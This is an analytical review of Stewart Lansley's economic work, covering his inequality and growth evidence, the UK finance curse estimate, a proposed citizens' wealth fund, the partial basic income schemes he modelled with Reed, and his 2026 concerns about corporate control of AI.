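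He uses 28 per cent again for the state's surplus of assets over debts in 1980, which has since become a deficit of 8 per cent. He writes that assets exceeded debts by 28 per cent, but on his chart he labels the figure as a percentage of national income, which is a different measure. The number may be correct for both measures, or he may have confused them.

Privatisation reduced what the state owns, but the public share of the country's wealth can also fall without any sales. If the state owns 28 per cent and the value of everything else doubles, its share drops to about 16 per cent. Public land and buildings have risen in price too, so this accounts for only part of the fall.

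Lansley cites Office for National Statistics figures for growth in Britain's output per head, which averaged 2.5 per cent a year in the 1970s and 1980s, 1.3 per cent in the 2010s and 0.3 per cent since 2020. He adds a chart of world growth that he labels as growth per head, but the World Bank series he cites is for total output. World population growth has slowed since the 1960s, so the chart overstates the slowdown in growth per head.

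The British figures do not fit his explanation well. Income inequality in Britain rose fastest in the 1980s, which fall within his period of good growth. The sharp slowdown came after 2008, and LSE's *Stagnation nation* describes 15 years of decline, not 40. The financial crisis, the pandemic and the rise in energy prices all held back growth in those years, and Lansley also blames the spending cuts that began in 2010. Inequality could have had a delayed effect, but these averages cannot separate it from the other causes.

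The largest number in the pamphlet is the £4,500 billion of growth that Britain is supposed to have lost between 1995 and 2015 because its finance sector was too big. It comes from Baker, Epstein and Montecino (2018), in *The UK's Finance Curse*, which Lansley dates to 2016. They started from earlier studies that compared many countries and found that lending to households and firms helps growth up to a point and then harms it. In simplified form, the equation is:

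growth = a + b × C − d × C²

Here C is private credit as a share of GDP, and b and d are positive numbers estimated from the data. Growth is highest when C equals b ÷ 2d, or roughly 90 to 100 per cent of GDP. Britain averaged 160 per cent. Baker and colleagues calculated how much faster the economy would have grown with credit at the best level, and the difference added up to £2,700 billion over the 20 years. The other £1,800 billion is their estimate of the cost of the financial crisis.

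The total equals about two and a half years of GDP, but the yearly losses are fairly small. The campaign group Tax Justice Network illustrates this with an economy that grows 1.2 percentage points less each year than it should. The economy is 1.2 per cent too small after one year, 2.4 per cent after two and 3.6 per cent after three, and over 20 years these gaps add up to about two and a half years' GDP.

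A small error in the estimated yearly loss would therefore change the total by hundreds of billions of pounds. The method also assumes that the best amount of credit for the average country is the best for Britain. Relative to GDP, the result is two to three times as large as the same approach gave for the United States, and Baker and colleagues call for more research to verify it. Lansley quotes the total without these cautions. The total is also an estimate of the harm from too much lending, which a country could have without very concentrated wealth.

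Lansley's broadest evidence is the growth of private wealth. In *Wealth, inequality, and the return of "luxury capitalism"*, Lansley (2024) puts it at almost seven times the size of the economy, up from three times in the 1970s, and points out that investment and productivity did not surge in the same way. In *Steering the ship*, he adds that more than half of the increase since 2010 came from rising asset prices.

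But asset prices also rise when interest rates fall. If a flat brings in £10,000 a year in rent, investors who want a 5 per cent return will pay £200,000 for it. If low interest rates lead them to accept 2.5 per cent, they will pay £400,000. The owner is then £200,000 richer, although the tenant pays the same rent. This gain is unearned, and it hurts people who hope to buy a flat, but the owner did not need any special power over the market to get it.

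Lansley accepts that policy contributed to this. In *Extractive capitalism and Britain's long pro-inequality bias* (Labour Hub, 2022), he criticised the Bank of England for creating close to £900 billion after 2008, which raised property and share prices and so helped people who were already wealthy. Mian, Straub and Sufi have argued that heavy saving by the rich pushes interest rates down, so inequality may also have contributed to low rates.

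Bauluz and colleagues found that rising prices accounted for about half of the worldwide increase in wealth relative to income since 1980. Like Lansley, they think politics and the balance of power explain more of the long-run changes than technology does. But they say their data are not good enough to measure how much each cause contributed.

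## What has he proposed, and what does he say about automation and AI?

Lansley's two largest proposals are an investment fund owned by all citizens and a basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no means test or work condition. Since 2016 he has linked the two, because the fund's returns could help pay for the basic income. Automation was at first one of his main arguments for both.

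### The citizens' wealth fund

*A Sharing Economy* (2016) made the general case for social wealth funds. Berry's *From socialising capital to socialising capitalism* (2016) says Lansley wanted to build them up from levies on windfalls and unproductive activity. The returns could pay for social housing, social care or a citizen's income. He thought Britain had squandered its North Sea oil revenue by not putting it into a fund like Norway's.

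Lansley, McCann and Schifferes (2018), in *Remodelling Capitalism*, turned the idea into a costed design. The government would set up a citizens' wealth fund, but citizens would own it in equal shares. A Board of Guardians, drawn from government, business, trade unions and the public, would set the investment and ethical rules. A citizens' council might advise the board, and professional managers would invest the money around the world. The board could never pay out more than the fund earned, and the law would stop ministers from taking money from it.

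The nearest existing model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil money and has paid residents an equal dividend every year since 1982. Up to 2018, the dividend ranged from $331 in 1984 to $2,072 in 2015. Britain has already spent its oil revenue, so its fund would start with £50bn from a 30-year government bond and £50bn of public assets, such as the Land Registry and the state's shares in the bank RBS. New taxes would then add £50bn a year, just under 2.5 per cent of GDP:

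- £22bn from personal wealth, for example through a yearly levy on property.
- £12bn from a "scrip tax", which companies pay in new shares.
- £10bn from windfall taxes, corporate fines and a charge on mergers.
- £6bn from National Insurance, by charging employees an extra 1p in the pound and ending the exemption for people over 65.

Under the scrip tax, a company with 1,000 shares would give the fund five new ones each year. The company would pay no cash, but its existing owners would own a slightly smaller part of it. The tax would apply to the 350 largest companies and stop after 20 years, once the fund owned about 10 per cent of each.

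The £10bn looks optimistic. Lansley and his co-authors cite three precedents: a levy on banks that raised about £400m in 1981, a windfall tax that raised £5bn in 1997, and a newer bank levy that raised £3bn in 2016/17. The first two were one-off taxes, and the revenue from the third already goes to the Treasury.

### How much would it pay?

The report assumes a return of 4 per cent a year after inflation, close to the 4.2 per cent that Norway's fund earned after costs between 1998 and 2017. At that rate, £100bn grows to £148bn in ten years, and ten yearly payments of £50bn grow to £600bn. The total is £748bn, somewhat more than the £713bn in the report's appendix. Part of the difference arises because the appendix seems to count only half the starting money. It shows a £100bn endowment, with nothing added, reaching £74bn after ten years, which is what £50bn would grow to. The other half may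 be missing because the state has to repay the bond.

From the tenth year the fund would pay out its whole return, so only new money would make it grow. The appendix shows it gaining £490bn every decade, reaching £1.7tn after 30 years and £2.7tn after 50. Lansley and his co-authors say the limit on the scrip tax would slow the fund's growth after 20 years, but these later totals assume the full £50bn keeps coming in. Without the scrip tax's £12bn, the fund would hold about £1.6tn after 30 years and £2.3tn after 50.

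A fund of £700bn would pay out £28bn a year, or about £430 for each person. If it also gave everyone £5,000 at age 25, another of the report's proposals, the yearly dividend would fall to £350. Both sums are much smaller than even the report's "starting level" basic income, which would pay most working-age adults £60 a week, or £3,120 a year. That basic income would have a net cost of about £60bn a year, and funding it would require a £1.5tn fund that would take just over 25 years to build.

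The dividend also looks small next to the taxes that would fund it. A government that raised the same £50bn a year and shared it out directly could pay everyone about £770 from the first year, but the fund would not pay that much until some time after its twentieth year. Lansley and colleagues accept that people would consume less at first. In return, later generations would own a lasting asset, and about 90 per cent of the money would come from levies on wealth.

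The delay also gives later governments time to abolish the fund. Sweden set up "wage-earner funds" in the early 1980s, paid for by a levy on its wealthiest shareholders. They had grown to the equivalent of about 7 per cent of the economy when an incoming Conservative government dismantled them in 1991. Lansley and his co-authors blame the trade unions' control of the funds and the public's lack of any direct stake. Cash dividends would give voters a reason to defend a British fund, but it would pay none for the first ten years.

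### Would such funds weaken the state?

Berry, then deputy director of the Sheffield Political Economy Research Institute, liked the idea of using a fund to pay a citizen's income. But he thought Lansley came close to treating social wealth funds as a cure for everything wrong with Britain's economy. He argued that if funds outside government control paid for housing and care, they might undermine the state's role in providing them. He also thought Lansley treated independence from government as good in itself, and so risked accepting the right's view that the state cannot be trusted.

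Two of Lansley's ideas particularly alarmed Berry: selling more state assets to raise money for the funds, and hypothecation, which means reserving a tax's revenue for one purpose. Berry feared that voters would protect the services they could see and let governments cut the rest. He also doubted that the government of the 1980s would have run an oil fund for progressive ends. Spending the oil revenue may instead have spared public services from deeper cuts.

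The 2018 design addresses some of this. It would move state assets into the fund instead of selling them, and it requires the fund's income to add to government spending rather than replace it. But such a rule is hard to enforce, because nobody can know what a government would have spent without the fund. The design also keeps hypothecation (earmarking revenue for specific spending).

The report shows how a fund could compete with public services for money. It describes a second fund that would make adult social care in England free, at a cost of £25–30bn a year. It says there would not be enough money for both funds at first, so voters would have to choose between free care and about £430 each. A third proposal, for local land trusts, avoids this conflict because the trusts would start with land the public already owns. They would lease some of it to private builders and aim for up to 100,000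 extra social homes a year.

### A full or a partial basic income?

In *Universal Basic Income*, Reed and Lansley (2016) tested five schemes on a computer model of the tax and benefit system. The model uses a large household survey and assumes that the schemes would not change how much anyone works.

Three of the schemes were full basic incomes, which replaced most means-tested benefits. Two cost £43bn and £35bn a year, even with the basic rate of income tax raised from 20p to 30p. The third saved about £53bn because it also abolished the personal allowance, the amount people can earn before they pay income tax. Under all three, 17 to 23 per cent of households in the poorest tenth lost more than a fifth of their income, and child poverty rose by 6 to 10 percentage points. Means-tested benefits pay some families large sums, and a flat payment of £73.10 a week per adult did not make up for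 losing them.

The other two were partial schemes, which paid less and kept the means-tested benefits. The better one paid £71 a week to adults over 25 and £59 for each child, at a gross cost of £209.5bn a year. Savings on other benefits brought in £40.7bn and higher taxes £160.6bn, leaving a net cost of £8.2bn. The net cost understates the size of the change, because the scheme would abolish the personal allowance, raise the basic rate of income tax to 25p and charge employees National Insurance on all their earnings.

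Lansley and Reed (2019) revised the partial scheme in *Basic Income for All*. The revised scheme would pay £60 a week to adults under 65, £40 for each child and £175 to people aged 65 and over, and would replace child benefit and the state pension. Means-tested benefits would stay, and the first £25 of the weekly payment would not reduce them.

A single worker who earned £20,000 in 2018/19 and claimed no benefits would receive £3,120 a year. If she paid National Insurance and the scheme's new 23p basic rate of income tax on all her earnings, her taxes would rise by about £3,980 and she would be £860 worse off. To avoid this, Lansley and Reed proposed charging only 15p on the first £11,850. Her taxes would then rise by about £3,030, leaving her about £90 better off. A partner with no earnings would keep the full £3,120.

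The 15p band costs £28bn a year, which is the scheme's entire net cost. Lansley and Reed point out that this roughly equals the cuts to benefits since 2010. In their model, child poverty falls from 28.7 to 18.1 per cent, working-age poverty from 20.2 to 15.7 per cent and pensioner poverty from 16.2 to 11.3 per cent. Three-quarters of households gain. But these results count the benefit of the 15p band and not the taxes that would pay for it. Adding another 3p to income tax, one of the suggested ways to raise the money, would leave some of those households worse off overall.

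A citizens' wealth fund would later raise the payments to £80 for adults and £50 for children. This would cost another £26bn a year, which a fund of £650bn would return annually. Lansley and Reed expected the fund to take 20 years to build, starting with £100bn and adding £25bn a year. On their assumptions, it should take less than 15 years if the fund paid nothing out until then.

*Universal Basic Income is affordable and feasible* (Reed, Johnson and colleagues, 2023), an article Lansley co-wrote, removed the £28bn gap with a starter scheme that pays for itself, mainly by cutting the personal allowance to £750 and raising tax rates. Child poverty falls by more than half, but slightly more households lose than gain. Nobody in the poorest tenth loses, but 33 per cent of the second-poorest tenth and 49 per cent of the third-poorest do. About half of the losers lose less than 5 per cent of their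 income. Compensating all the losers in the poorest three-tenths would cost about £2.4bn in the first year.

| Scheme | Weekly payment per adult | Weekly payment per child | Net yearly cost | Child poverty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reed and Lansley, 2016, partial | £71 | £59 | £8.2bn | 16.4% to 9.1% |
| Lansley and Reed, 2019, first stage | £60 | £40 | £28bn | 28.7% to 18.1% |
| Lansley and Reed, 2019, with fund | £80 | £50 | £28bn, plus £26bn from the fund | 28.7% to 15.6% |
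| Reed and colleagues, 2023, starter | £63 | £41 | About zero | 27.3% to 12.5% |

The payments are for working-age adults, and the 2016 payments are for those over 25. The 2016 poverty rates are lower partly because they do not take housing costs into account.

The 2023 article also tested more generous schemes. The largest would lift everyone to the Minimum Income Standard, an estimate, based partly on the public's views, of what households need for a socially acceptable life. It would leave a gap of £284bn a year, or require income tax rates of 65p, 85p and 95p in the pound. Reed and colleagues list other possible sources of revenue, including a wealth tax, higher capital gains tax and VAT on private school fees. The four main ones would together raise £27bn, less than a tenth of the gap. They also expect better health to save public money, but the savings they have modelled so far, from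 less anxiety and depression among people aged 14 to 24, amount to tens of millions of pounds. The claim in the article's title therefore holds for the starter scheme but not for the full one.

### What does a partial scheme leave out?

Martinelli (2019), in *A Basic Income Trilemma*, accepts that a partial basic income can be affordable and still protect the poor, but objects that it gives up much of the idea's appeal. Supporters hope to end means tests, intrusive checks and rules that make claimants look for work, and to give people enough security to refuse a bad job. A partial scheme keeps the old benefits and most of those problems. Martinelli argues that a government can have at most two of three things: a reasonable cost, enough support for people in need and a much simpler system.

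Lansley and Reed's own figures support him. Under their 2019 scheme, the share of households in the poorest tenth that claim means-tested benefits falls only from 76 to 70 per cent, and in the second-poorest tenth it falls from 84 to 74 per cent.

Lansley and Reed present the partial scheme as a first step and argue that even a low guaranteed minimum is worth having. That seems right for someone whose benefits have been stopped, because the £60 would still arrive every week. But few people could leave a job and live on it. The schemes' main achievement is to reduce poverty, and a government could do some of that without a basic income. Lansley and Reed say that several parts of the plan, such as higher child benefit, are worth introducing separately.

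### From robots to corporate power

In 2016, Reed and Lansley called automation "one of the most compelling arguments" for a basic income. They acknowledged that economists disagreed about its likely effects. Robert Gordon expected them to be much weaker than many people predicted, while Andy Haldane of the Bank of England warned that very many jobs could be at risk. Reed and Lansley sided with the pessimists, expecting machines to weaken job prospects at almost every level, from manual work to the professions, and company owners to take most of the gains.

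The basic income would protect people who lost work, and the fund would give everyone a share of the profits. If automation made a company more profitable, its share price should rise, along with the value of the shares it had given the fund. Reed and Lansley calculated that a levy of 0.5 per cent on Britain's 100 largest companies would raise over £8bn a year. They also thought cash payments would support demand for goods if less of the country's income went to wages.

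By 2019 they no longer relied on job forecasts, writing that their proposals "aren't based on unknowable job loss predictions" and were desirable however the technology developed. They still expected prolonged upheaval, with low-paid jobs replacing middle-paying ones, and wanted a fund to capture some of the gains. The 2023 article bases its case on poverty, insecurity and health instead.

In *Steering the ship*, published in May 2026, Lansley says that AI investment comes with "hyped claims" and that the promised boost to productivity "may or may not materialise", but his main concern is who controls the technology. He thinks governments should be weighing its risks and rewards, but that capital is setting the rules and government is "largely helpless" to control the speed or nature of the change. He expects AI to weaken state regulation further and to strengthen corporate and financial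 control. Britain is particularly exposed because its AI infrastructure will depend on deals with American companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, and on how much subsidy it offers them.

This is a problem for the earlier scheme. A levy on Britain's largest listed companies would take nothing directly from American ones. The fund could buy shares in them, but only at the market price.

Under the 2026 programme, the state could also take stakes in companies it subsidises and pass them to a citizens' wealth fund. Lansley does not limit this to AI, but it would cover the subsidised deals he describes. He does not say how large the stakes should be, and a government that badly wants a data centre may be in a weak position to demand a stake.

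The programme does not mention a basic income. The fund's returns would go to "socially beneficial activity", which could but need not include cash dividends. Lansley also proposes a tax on wealth above £2 million. He would reserve the revenue for services such as social care, whereas in 2018 he wanted wealth taxes to build up the fund.

Most of the other measures deal with control of the economy. He would limit the debt that buyers can use in takeovers, restrict private equity in social care and children's services, and gradually return water, energy and public transport to collective ownership. He would also replace the section of the Companies Act 2006 that, in his view, allows directors to put shareholders first. He gives a cost or an estimated effect for few of these measures.

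They still address his worry about AI better than the fund does. Under the 2018 design, the fund's managers would aim for the highest return that the ethical rules allowed. A small stake would give the public some of the profits if AI succeeded, but very little say over how companies used it.
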